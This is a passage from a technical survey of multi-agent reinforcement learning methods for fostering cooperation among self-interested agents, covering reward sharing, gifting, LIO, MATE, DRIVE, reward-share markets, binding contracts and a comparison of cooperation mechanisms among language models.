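Seeing the true rewards was sometimes a disadvantage. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner, so agents with a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating. The version that worked corrected for this by also estimating each agent's future rewards. It failed when agents could see only part of the map, because the estimates then varied with what each agent could see, and the inequity-averse agents mistook that variation for inequality.

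### The Sharer's Dilemma

If sharing is voluntary, an agent may do better by not sharing while others do. *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two simulated markets with 10, 50 or 100 producers, where overproduction lowers everyone's reward. Each sharing agent chose how much to produce and how much of its reward to give away, and the other agents split that payment equally. The sharing agents therefore learned how much to share, whereas the proportions above were fixed. Non-sharers chose only their production.

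Total reward rose with the number of sharers, but non-sharers earned more than the sharers around them. Belzner and colleagues conclude that a self-interested agent has no clearly rational choice, because sharing exposes it to exploitation and refusing may reduce its own return. Comparing sharers with non-sharers doesn't show whether an agent would gain by ceasing to share, because the group would then have one fewer sharer and the agent could earn less than it does now.

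It is also unclear why these agents shared at all. For any given set of actions, a payment lowers the payer's own utility, and the agents chose their payments regardless of what the others did, so a perfect optimiser would pay nothing. The learning method always kept some random variation in the payments and raised negative ones to zero, so part of the observed sharing may be a by-product of exploration. The agents also had no memory, so they could not withhold payments from those who never shared.

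The dilemma does arise with fixed proportions when there are more than two agents. In the three-player game, each cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two, and each defector gains 1. If all three exchange rewards, each keeping 0.6 of its own, they all cooperate and earn 3 each. If one stays out and the other two exchange rewards in the same proportion, the pair still cooperate, because 1.5 each is better than the 1 they would get without any agreement. The outsider defects and earns 4.

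Each agent would therefore prefer that the other two share rewards without it. If two agents refuse to share, no exchange takes place and everyone gets 1. An agreement that takes effect only when all three join would remove the incentive to stay out, since an agent that stayed out would also get 1. But this works only if the other two are willing to reject a two-agent agreement that would benefit them both.

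## Paying other agents while they learn

An agent can decide at every step whether to reward another agent and how much, instead of committing to a fixed share. It can then pay for the behaviour it wants and stop paying when that behaviour changes. But this decision is harder. Willis and colleagues point out that a strategy must now specify a payment for every combination of actions in every situation, whereas a fixed exchange needs only one commitment in advance.

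### Giving as an extra action

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simply added giving to the actions an agent can take. They used a version of Harvest in which ten agents learned by deep Q-learning. A "gifting beam" split 1 point of reward equally among the agents it reached. They compared three rules for the cost:

- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses 1 point for every gift.
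- With a fixed budget, each agent gets 40 points per episode that it can only give away.
- With a replenishable budget, this allowance starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent collects.

Only the zero-sum rule leaves the total reward unchanged. With either budget, a gift costs the giver nothing and adds reward to the game.

Agents without gifts and agents with either kind of budget overharvested from about episode 1,500 to 3,500 of training. The performance of zero-sum agents dipped only briefly and reached its final level at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

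These agents were probably not rewarding each other for restraint. They could not tell one another apart, and the free gifts had no such effect even though they were worth just as much to recipients. The zero-sum agents also began using their tagging beam much earlier. In the end, all groups preserved the apples by tagging one another, which removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev et al., 2021) proves that not giving is always better for a player in a one-shot game. A zero-sum gift of g lowers the giver's payoff by g and cannot change what the others do, because everyone acts at the same time. Adding gifts therefore creates no new pure-strategy equilibrium, and agents that reach an equilibrium have stopped giving.

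Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in a Stag Hunt where agents get 2 points each for hunting together and always get 1 for foraging. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the level of risk. The agents learned by deep Q-learning and could give 10 points at a time. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with everyone hunting.

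| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (−2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (−6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (−10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, repeated for ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting was risky, although most runs still ended in foraging. Wang and colleagues attribute this to gifts making hunting less risky. But in the one-shot game, an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift cannot change which choice gives it more reward.

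Their gradient analysis allows another explanation, based on the reward an agent loses by giving. As an agent learns to stop giving, its policy shifts towards the actions without a gift, and it shifts most towards whichever of these is already more likely. An agent that leans towards hunting therefore becomes even more likely to hunt. This matters a great deal at medium risk, because hunting is the better choice only if the other agent hunts more than seven eighths of the time.

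Giving can last in a repeated game if the recipient makes its later behaviour depend on gifts. But a recipient that learns from reward may need many updates before it responds, which usually come after the episode has ended. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that standard reinforcement learning counts only the rewards within one episode. The giver therefore loses reward by giving but gets no credit for the later change in the recipient.

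### Learning what to pay for

Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, solves this problem by differentiating through the recipient's learning step. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions. For each other agent, the network outputs a payment between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

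1. The agents play an episode and pay one another according to their incentive functions.
2. Each recipient takes a policy gradient step on its reward from the game plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

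Let η be the parameters of agent 1's incentive function and θ₂ those of agent 2's policy. With learning rate β, the recipient's new parameters are

θ̂₂ = θ₂ + β Σₜ G₂(t) ∇ log π₂(aₜ | oₜ),

where aₜ and oₜ are its action and observation at time t, and G₂(t) is its discounted reward from then on, including payments. By the chain rule, the gradient of agent 1's game reward J₁ with respect to η is

(∂θ̂₂/∂η)ᵀ ∇J₁(θ̂₂),

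with one such term for each recipient. The first factor measures how the payments changed the recipient's parameters, and the second measures how much those changes are worth to the giver. The first factor is easy to calculate because the payments are part of G₂ and come from a network that the giver can differentiate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agents cooperate with probabilities p and q, and agent 1 pays c when agent 2 cooperates and d when it defects. Agent 2 changes q by

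β(c − d − 1 − p).

Each unit of q is worth 4 − p to agent 1, so the gradient is β(4 − p) for c and −β(4 − p) for d. Agent 1 learns to pay more for cooperation and less for defection. If p is 0.5, agent 2 begins to cooperate more once c − d exceeds 1.5.

LIO resembles LOLA in differentiating through an opponent's learning step. But a LOLA agent must use the same actions to earn reward and influence its opponent, while LIO separates the two tasks. LIO also waits for the recipient's actual update and measures its effect in a new episode, whereas LOLA predicts the update beforehand. To test whether waiting helps, Yang and colleagues tried a variant that used the same episode for the update and for measuring its effect. Its results varied more, and the giver earned less and paid more than necessary.

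### Where the cost is counted

Paying for cooperation can remove the dilemma whether or not the payment is deducted from the payer's own reward. In the table, each agent pays 2 whenever the other cooperates. The middle row lists the defector's reward first.

| Outcome | No payments | Payments deducted | Payments not deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 5, 2 |
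| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both versions with payments, cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agent does, and a payment slightly above 2 makes it strictly better. A recipient's incentives are the same in both versions because what an agent pays depends only on the other agent's action.

When agents deduct their payments from their own rewards, mutual cooperation still yields a total reward of 6. Without the deduction, the total is 10, and it would be 26 if each agent paid 10 for cooperation. The extra reward has to come from somewhere, such as an outside party that subsidises cooperation. Lupu and Precup compare their fixed budget to the incentives a government might give companies. Without a deduction, the payer also has no reason to keep its payments small or to pay only for useful behaviour. A fair measure of success therefore counts only the rewards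 from the game, not the payments.

LIO does not deduct payments from the reward that the giver's policy maximises. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, a later study of gifting, points out the same difference: its 2024 account of LIO notes that the incentive function sets the payments and the giver doesn't take them out of its own reward. The cost appears only in the objective of the incentive function, which is

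giver's game reward in the new episode − α × total payments in the first episode.

Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not bear a cost it has no control over. That argument does not cover the coefficient α. A full deduction would require α = 1, and they generally used far less, with 0 in their IPD experiments and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Escape Room α was 1, but a separate Adam optimiser applied the cost with a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the objective. Because Adam rescales gradients, this value of α does not amount to a full deduction either.

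They found that a large α drove payments to zero before the agents could learn what payments achieve. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Raising c by one unit costs agent 1 an average of q in the first episode and gains it β(4 − p) in the next. If p and q are both 0.5 and β is 0.1, the cost is 0.5 and the gain is 0.35, so the payment falls when the full cost is deducted (α = 1). If β is 0.001 and p and q are unchanged, the payment grows only if α is below 0.007.

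Yet paying is worthwhile over a longer period. If agent 1 turned agent 2 from a defector into a cooperator, it would gain 3.5 per round, for a payment of little more than 1.5. LIO doesn't account for this because it compares the whole payment with the benefit from a single learning step. LOLA has the same limitation, and Yang and colleagues suggest differentiating through several of the recipient's updates instead.

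### LIO's results

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a version of the IPD where they can't react to earlier rounds. With the payoffs used in the LOLA experiments, an agent always gains 1 by defecting and 2 from the other agent's cooperation. Each agent therefore steadily raises its payment for cooperation and lowers its payment for defection, until the difference exceeds 1 and both learn to cooperate. The proof uses exact gradients and does not charge agents for the payments they make.

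In 20 runs of the memory-one IPD with sampled play, pairs of LIO agents came close to −2, the combined reward for full cooperation. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary policy gradient learner instead paid the learner to cooperate and defected itself, for a combined reward of about −3. The learner cannot pay, so the LIO agent has no incentive to cooperate. The learner gets 1 less from the game itself than it would under mutual defection, so the LIO agent needs to pay it only slightly more than 1 to keep it cooperating. The LIO agent could then keep nearly all the gains, as in extortion.

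In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 for pulling the lever and gains 10 for leaving through the door. The best possible total is 9 in the two-agent game and 8 in the three-agent game, where two agents must pull the lever. LIO agents came close to both totals, while standard policy gradient learners never solved the game. Learners that could give reward as an ordinary action, including LOLA agents, succeeded only in some runs.

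Part of that difference may arise because policy gradient agents that gave reward as an action had the full amount deducted from the reward their policies maximised, while LIO's policies maximised reward without this deduction. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of differentiating through the recipient's learning.

In another version of Escape Room, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. The agent at the door used LIO and the other used a policy gradient. Their total reward came close to 9, but the agent at the lever ended with an average reward below zero, counting payments, when it would have got zero by staying where it was. Yang and colleagues explain that the payments didn't have to stay above 1, the penalty for pulling the lever, because once the recipient had a habit of pulling it, it explored too little to unlearn the habit. The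 LIO agent therefore still got cooperation later on while paying less than the penalty.

The Cleanup experiments used two agents on small maps, with five runs for each method. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than ordinary actor-critic learners or agents with inequity aversion did, and came close to a centralised learner trained on the total reward. The actor-critic learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

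Yang and colleagues also paired the apple collector with scripted agents to test which actions it rewarded. For much of training, it gave more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it began to reward misses as well. The partner it trained with no longer missed, so it had no recent experience from which to learn not to reward misses.

### What a LIO agent must know about recipients

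In its basic form, LIO needs the recipient's policy parameters and learning rule. The decentralised version fits a model of the recipient's policy to the recipient's past actions, then uses the model to simulate the recipient's update. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, though more slowly. It still requires the recipient's observations, actions and rewards, or estimates of them, and assumes that the recipient learns by policy gradient.

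Yang and colleagues argue that these requirements hold wherever incentives are feasible, because a giver needs the same information to pay sensibly. This claim seems too strong. An agent can pay another for cleaning a river after seeing only that the river is clean. It needs the other agent's observations, rewards and learning rule to predict how the payment will change that agent's future behaviour.

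Recipients cannot refuse a payment in LIO. Since payments are never negative, refusing one would only lower a recipient's immediate reward. But the agent at the lever would have done better if it had never learned from the payments. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent recipient might accept some payments and reject others. They leave open the question of how to prevent givers from exploiting recipients.

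### MATE

The Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the learned incentive function with a fixed protocol. Agents exchange tokens, each worth the same amount of reward, x. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) gives the rules for each step of play:

1. In the request phase, each agent checks whether it is doing at least as well as before, for instance by comparing its reward with its average for the episode. If it is, it sends a token worth x to every neighbour.
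2. In the response phase, each recipient adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It replies with x if it passes and with −x if it fails.
3. Each agent adds to its reward the largest request it received and the smallest response.

Suppose x is 1 and an agent defects against a cooperator. The defector gets 5, which is more than usual, so it sends a token. The cooperator got 0 and is worse off than usual even with the token, so it replies with −1. The defector ends up with 4 and the cooperator with 1. If both had cooperated, each would have received one token as a request and another as a response, for a total of 5 each.

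Sending a token does not reduce the sender's reward. When only one agent defects, the total reward stays at 5 because one agent gains a token and the other loses one. When both cooperate, the total rises from 6 to 10, so the protocol subsidizes cooperation.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out how large the token must be. Write R for the reward for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection whatever the other agent does if

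x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

For the payoffs used here, this is 1. The result assumes that two defectors exchange no tokens. But an agent sends a token even if it is only doing as well as before, which is always true when its reward is constant. Two agents that keep defecting could therefore exchange tokens and earn 3 each, while an agent that switched to cooperation would get 1, so mutual defection would again be an equilibrium.

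*MEDIATE* (2024) reports that MATE scored higher than naive learning, LIO and gifting on total reward and equality. The paper names the preset token value as MATE's central limitation and proposes a way for agents to set the value themselves. *AI Mother Tongue* (2025) reports that MATE was also robust in experiments to communication failures and to agents that deviated from the protocol.

The payoffs may partly explain this robustness. A defector that sends no token receives no negative reply, so it keeps its full payoff of 5. Mutual cooperation also yields 5 when x = 1, and more with a larger token. Breaking the protocol therefore gains an agent nothing against a cooperator, but only because of the subsidy.

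### DRIVE

A token of fixed value works only while the game's rewards stay on a similar scale. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma were ten times as large, the token would have to be at least 10. A token of 1 would give a lone defector 49 and mutual cooperators 32 each, so the dilemma would return. LIO has a similar weakness because its payments have a fixed maximum.

Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), takes the size of the payment from the rewards themselves. When an agent does at least as well as its value function predicted, it sends its current reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour j replies to agent i with the difference

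Δᵢⱼ = j's average reward so far in the current round of training − i's current reward.

Agent i adds the difference to its own reward and agent j subtracts it. If several neighbours reply, agent i uses only the lowest difference, so the worst-off neighbour determines the penalty.

If an agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, it reports a reward of 5 to the cooperator, whose average is 0, so the difference is −5. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 5. When both agents cooperate or both defect, the difference is zero and they exchange nothing. The table compares these payoffs with those under MATE when x is 1. The middle row lists the defector's reward first.

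| Outcome | MATE | DRIVE | MATE, all rewards × 10 | DRIVE, all rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 32, 32 | 30, 30 |
| One defects | 4, 1 | 0, 5 | 49, 1 | 0, 50 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

Altmann and colleagues prove that, in every prisoner's dilemma, DRIVE makes cooperating better than defecting whatever the other agent does. They also prove that this holds when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount, since a shift cancels out of the differences and scaling affects everything equally. For longer games, they prove that such changes don't affect learning, provided the agents use a policy gradient with normalised returns. They don't prove that the agents will learn to cooperate.

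The agents exchange payoffs of 5 and 0 only when one defects repeatedly. Suppose an agent defects once after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Its partner's average is then 2.7, so the defector ends up with 2.7, only 0.3 less than from cooperating, and the partner with 2.3. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that the penalty responds to sustained exploitation rather than one unlucky round.

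Between two agents, DRIVE transfers reward without changing the total, because one agent subtracts exactly what the other adds. In larger groups, the total can change. If one agent keeps earning 5 while two neighbours earn 0, it loses 5 once but each neighbour gains 5, so the total rises from 5 to 10.

The guarantee also requires that all agents measure reward on the same scale. Suppose agent 1's payoffs are ten times agent 2's, and both cooperate and earn a steady 30 and 3. Each is doing as well as predicted, so both send requests, and the exchanges change their rewards to −24 and 57. Because of the difference in units, the protocol penalises agent 1 as if it were exploiting agent 2, even though it has cooperated throughout. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes homogeneous populations.

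### Tests with changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO, inequity aversion and naive learning in the IPD, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a 12-agent version of Harvest. They ran each method 20 times. When the rewards stayed fixed, DRIVE and MATE did best in both versions of the Coin Game and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead.

They then multiplied the rewards by a factor that changed during training, in four ways:

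- a steady rise from 1 to 5
- a decay from 1 to about 0.02
- a jump to 10 at the start, followed by smaller steps upwards
- a wave that repeatedly took the factor close to zero, with a very small constant added to the rewards

The first three reward changes had little effect on DRIVE. The wave caused brief drops in cooperation when all rewards were nearly equal, but DRIVE recovered each time. LIO held up in the four-agent Coin Game and deteriorated in the other games. In the IPD, multiplying the rewards by 10 raised the gain from defecting to 10, while LIO could give a reward of at most 3. MATE withstood only the steady rise in Harvest, and sometimes did worse than naive learning.

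The token formula explains why MATE fails when rewards grow, but not why it fails when they shrink, since a token of 1 is then more than large enough. The reason may be that defectors also exchange tokens. If those tokens are worth far more than the game's rewards, two defectors receive almost as much as two cooperators.

DRIVE also did better than LOLA and POLA-DiCE in the IPD and the two-agent Coin Game. This is weaker evidence, because Altmann and colleagues took the results for those two methods from the original papers instead of rerunning them, and Zhao and colleagues had described LOLA's original Coin Game results as irreproducible. The methods also differ in kind, since DRIVE changes every agent's rewards, while LOLA doesn't need the opponent's agreement.

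### Agents that break the protocol

DRIVE depends on honest reports, but a self-interested agent has reason not to give them. In Altmann and colleagues' analysis, a lone defector keeps its full reward if it sends no request. With the payoffs used here, it gets 5, compared with 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting while following the protocol. They argue that such an agent loses the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. But the exchange gains two cooperators nothing, so an agent that defects in secret gives up very little. DRIVE is more vulnerable to this kind of defection than MATE, which subsidises mutual cooperation.

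The agent that replies can also cheat. It calculates the difference itself and subtracts it from its own reward, so by claiming a lower average it gains more and the other agent loses more. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could lead to unjustified penalties, and leave protections such as random audits to future work.

In larger groups, a defector that sends requests still faces a penalty if at least one of its neighbours replies honestly. But an agent that always defects and never sends a request avoids the penalty, however many of its neighbours are honest. According to Altmann and colleagues, no scheme in which agents pay or penalise one another based on self-reported signals can punish such an agent.

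## Trading reward shares and signing contracts

DRIVE does not penalise a defector that never reports its reward. Agents can avoid this problem by agreeing on transfers before they act, if something outside their control records what they do and transfers the reward. In all the experiments below, the software that runs the game does both.

### Markets for shares and actions

*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) adds market actions to an ordinary game, so that agents can make offers alongside their normal moves. The offers are for either shares in an agent's future reward (the shareholder market) or particular actions (the action market). A market function redistributes the rewards after each step. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) lets two agents swap equal percentages of their rewards.

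| Stage | Shareholder market | Action market | Share swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | One agent offers to sell a share, another asks to buy | One agent names an action it will pay another to take | Each agent chooses to hold more or less of its own reward |
| Acceptance | The offer and the request coincide | The other agent takes that action in the same step | Both choose the same change |
| Play | Any action | Any action | Any action |
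| Settlement | The seller pays a fixed dividend from later rewards | The first agent pays a set price | Each reward is divided according to the holdings |

In Schmid and colleagues' markets, an agent normally pays only when it has earned a positive reward. Otherwise the market records a debt, which may still be unpaid when the episode ends.

A share gives its holder a reason to help the agent that issued it. In the Refinery game of Schmid and colleagues, a refining agent can eat a raw unit for a reward of 0.02, or refine it so that a consuming agent can eat it for a reward of 5. Without trade, the refiner eats the unit. If it owns a share d of the consumer's reward, refining is worth 5d to it, so any share above 0.4 per cent makes refining the better choice. A lone consumer gains even if it gives the share away for nothing, since it would otherwise have nothing to eat. But if several consumers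 can reach the same refined units, each would prefer the others to give away shares.

In the second game, Smartfactory, each agent must visit a set of machines, and a machine stops working for eight steps after each use. An agent earns 5 for finishing a high-priority task and 1 for a low-priority task, so agents with low-priority tasks should sometimes let others go first. Schmid and colleagues trained groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on both games with deep Q-learning and PPO. In every setting, agents with one of the two markets earned the highest total reward. Higher prices and dividends gave more of the total to agents with low-priority tasks, but also made the outcome less efficient in the shareholder market.

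PPO did worse with the action market, possibly because offers add so many actions. Even if agents can make only one offer at a time, each agent in a game with 16 agents and five moves must choose among 380 combinations of a move and an offer.

The result in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret. Q-learners came to cooperate consistently only when the price was negative, at −1.9. At that price, an agent that names an action receives 1.9 whenever the other agent takes it, so naming "defect" fines the other agent for defecting, without its consent. An agent gains most by naming the action its partner is more likely to take. Once both cooperate, each should therefore start fining cooperation, so the incentives within a single round don't explain why cooperation lasted.

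### Accepting or declining a share

Both agents in the prisoner's dilemma gain if each keeps at most 60 per cent of its own reward (see the section on fixed proportions). But whether self-interested agents agree to this exchange depends on when they decide.

In one version tested by Kölle and colleagues, each agent chose in every round both whether to cooperate and whether to pool rewards. The agents split the total equally only if both chose to pool. With the payoffs used here, agent 1 would earn:

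| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 cooperates and pools | Agent 2 cooperates only | Agent 2 defects and pools | Agent 2 defects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and pool | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Cooperate only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect and pool | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The agents learned to defect. Kölle and colleagues call defecting without pooling a dominant action, which is slightly too strong, because cooperating and pooling does better against an opponent that defects and pools. But a defector never gains by pooling, and once both agents rule out defecting and pooling, defecting without pooling is at least as good as any other action.

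Agents did learn to cooperate when they could trade lasting shares of their rewards. Each started with all of its own reward, and the shares carried over from round to round until both agents agreed to change them. An agent therefore couldn't take back its share just before defecting. Learning was slow, and agents trading in blocks of 50 per cent moved towards mutual defection before returning to cooperation. With blocks of 10 per cent, they settled on keeping about 40 per cent of their own reward, though with that study's payoffs, keeping two thirds would have been low enough for cooperation.

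In Cleanup, Kölle and colleagues had two agents choose at the start of each episode what percentage of their own reward to keep, and the higher choice applied to both. One agent then became the cleaner and the other collected apples. The map favored these roles because the cleaner started in the river and the collector near the apples. The combined reward reached only about 11, and it was unclear whether it would stay there. In a three-agent version, one agent learned to clean when the agents shared rewards, but none did otherwise.

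When the higher choice applies to both agents, neither has to share more than it wants, but either can hold out. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma wants to keep 60 per cent of its own reward and the other insists on 80 per cent, both keep 80 per cent. The game then resembles Chicken, so an agent that expects its partner to give way has a reason to insist.

An agent that expects to earn more than its partner may also object to swapping equal percentages of their rewards. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker that sets prices.

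### Formal contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents sign binding agreements about transfers. They add a negotiation to the start of the game:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which lists the transfers between agents for each combination of situation and actions. Transfers must add up to zero, and the contract can include a payment for signing.
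2. Every agent accepts or rejects the proposal. A single rejection cancels it, and the agents play the original game.
3. If all accept, they play under the contract. They can still take any action.
4. The environment adds the transfers to their rewards automatically.

For example, a contract for the prisoner's dilemma could require a defector to pay the other agent 2.5. Two defectors' payments cancel out, so mutual defection still gives 1 each. A lone defector and its partner get 2.5 each. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, so both can expect 3 if they sign and 1 if they don't.

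The proposer can earn more by also asking the other agent for a payment when it signs. If the proposer asks for 2, it earns 5 in total and leaves the other agent with 1, the same as that agent would get by refusing. The proposer therefore takes the whole gain from cooperation, whereas the target in the extortion examples kept some of it.

This self-interest is also why the contract leads to the best joint outcome. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game has the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy in any situation, including situations that never arise. The proof has three main steps:

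- The other agents reject any contract that gives them less than they would get without one. The proposer can therefore earn at most the best possible total minus what the others would get without a contract.
- It can reach that limit with a contract that heavily fines any departure from the best joint policy and collects the gains through signing payments.
- A contract that led to a lower total would leave the proposer with less, so it has no reason to choose one.

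The lowest offer the others might accept leaves them indifferent between accepting and refusing. If they refused it, the proposer could win them over with a slightly higher offer, but it would always do better by raising the offer by even less. It would then have no best offer, so refusal cannot be part of an equilibrium. Learning agents are less exact, and a small error could lead them to reject the offer or depart from its terms. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies contracts between a principal and the agents it pays, and uses small extra payments to discourage such departures.

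The theorem requires that all agents observe the full state of the game and that the available contracts be flexible enough to punish any departure from the agreed policy. Normally, the contract must depend on the current state and everyone's actions. If the next state always reveals who departed, the contract can depend on the current and next states instead. Whoever writes the contract doesn't need access to the agents' parameters or learning rules, but must know the best joint policy.

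Only one agent may propose contracts, though it may do so repeatedly. If several agents can propose at different times, the first may choose a contract that lets it demand more from the next proposer, even if this lowers the total reward. Limiting the size of transfers could make the division of rewards fairer, but might reduce the total.

### Learning which contracts to sign

In the experiments, the designers reduced each contract to one adjustable number:

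| Game | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Agents pay the others in proportion to what they fail to invest |
| Harvest | An agent pays the others for eating an apple with fewer than four apples nearby |
| Cleanup | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays cars for staying behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance |

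Emergency Merge shows why the contract needs payments. The ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would reject an agreement that only required them to wait, because they would get nothing in return.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents with PPO. With ordinary training, contracts produced the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma but worked poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The researchers suggest that proposers settled on contracts before the agents had learned how to play under them.

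The solution, called MOCA, trains agents in two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, they play under randomly chosen contracts and learn what each is worth. Their play then stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. MOCA did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise total reward in every test of Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge except Harvest with two agents, who rarely interfered with each other and did best when trained separately.

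The single controller had to search through every combination of the agents' actions and often fell short of the best possible total, so doing better than the controller doesn't mean exceeding that total. MOCA also relaxes the requirement for unanimous consent during training. To decide whether a contract passes, it uses the acceptance probabilities of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. With eight agents, it ignores the other five each time.

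### Why agents need a veto

Without a veto, binding promises can make a good outcome worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with an uneven version of Chicken, building on an earlier finding by Jackson and Wilkie. In the example, player 1 promises to pay 20 if it swerves and player 2 goes straight.

| Outcome | Before the promise | After the promise |
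|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only player 2 goes straight | 1, 2 | −19, 22 |
| Only player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both go straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Player 1 now prefers to go straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has to swerve. The total falls from a possible 3 to 2, but player 1 gets 2 instead of 1. Player 1 never has to pay, because the promised payment deters it from swerving.

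If player 2 could cancel the promise and return to the original game, this threat would no longer work. Where agents have no such veto, Geffner and colleagues propose that the agents make promises in small steps. Suppose two players get 0 each if both choose A, −2 each if their choices differ, and 10 and −3 if both choose B. The first player promises to pay 1 if both play B, then another 1, until the promise reaches 6 and the payoffs for both playing B are 4 and 3. Both must agree to continue after each step. If either departs from the plan, they stop and play A. Because each step adds at most 1, one extra promise can't make it worthwhile to switch away from both playing A.

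Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, a staged procedure can support any division of the highest total payoff that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. They show that suitable strategies exist, but not that learning agents would find them.

### Contracts between language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation between language models. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and kept its weights fixed.

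The models played four games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, these were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models three times, except under reputation, where partners changed each round. The arrangements were:

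- **Repetition:** players meet the same partner again and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners and see each new partner's recent history. An extended version also includes the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them, following a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contract:** every player proposes a set of payments, and the players vote for all the proposals they approve of. The winner takes effect only if everyone then signs it.

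The game scores in the table are the study's average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
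| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the highest average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In that game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, where repetition did best, the success rate was between 50 and 67 per cent for every model except Claude, which reached 83 per cent. GPT-4o and Qwen also failed to solve a Stag Hunt with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

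The ranking also depends on which models are playing. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more gradually became more common. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

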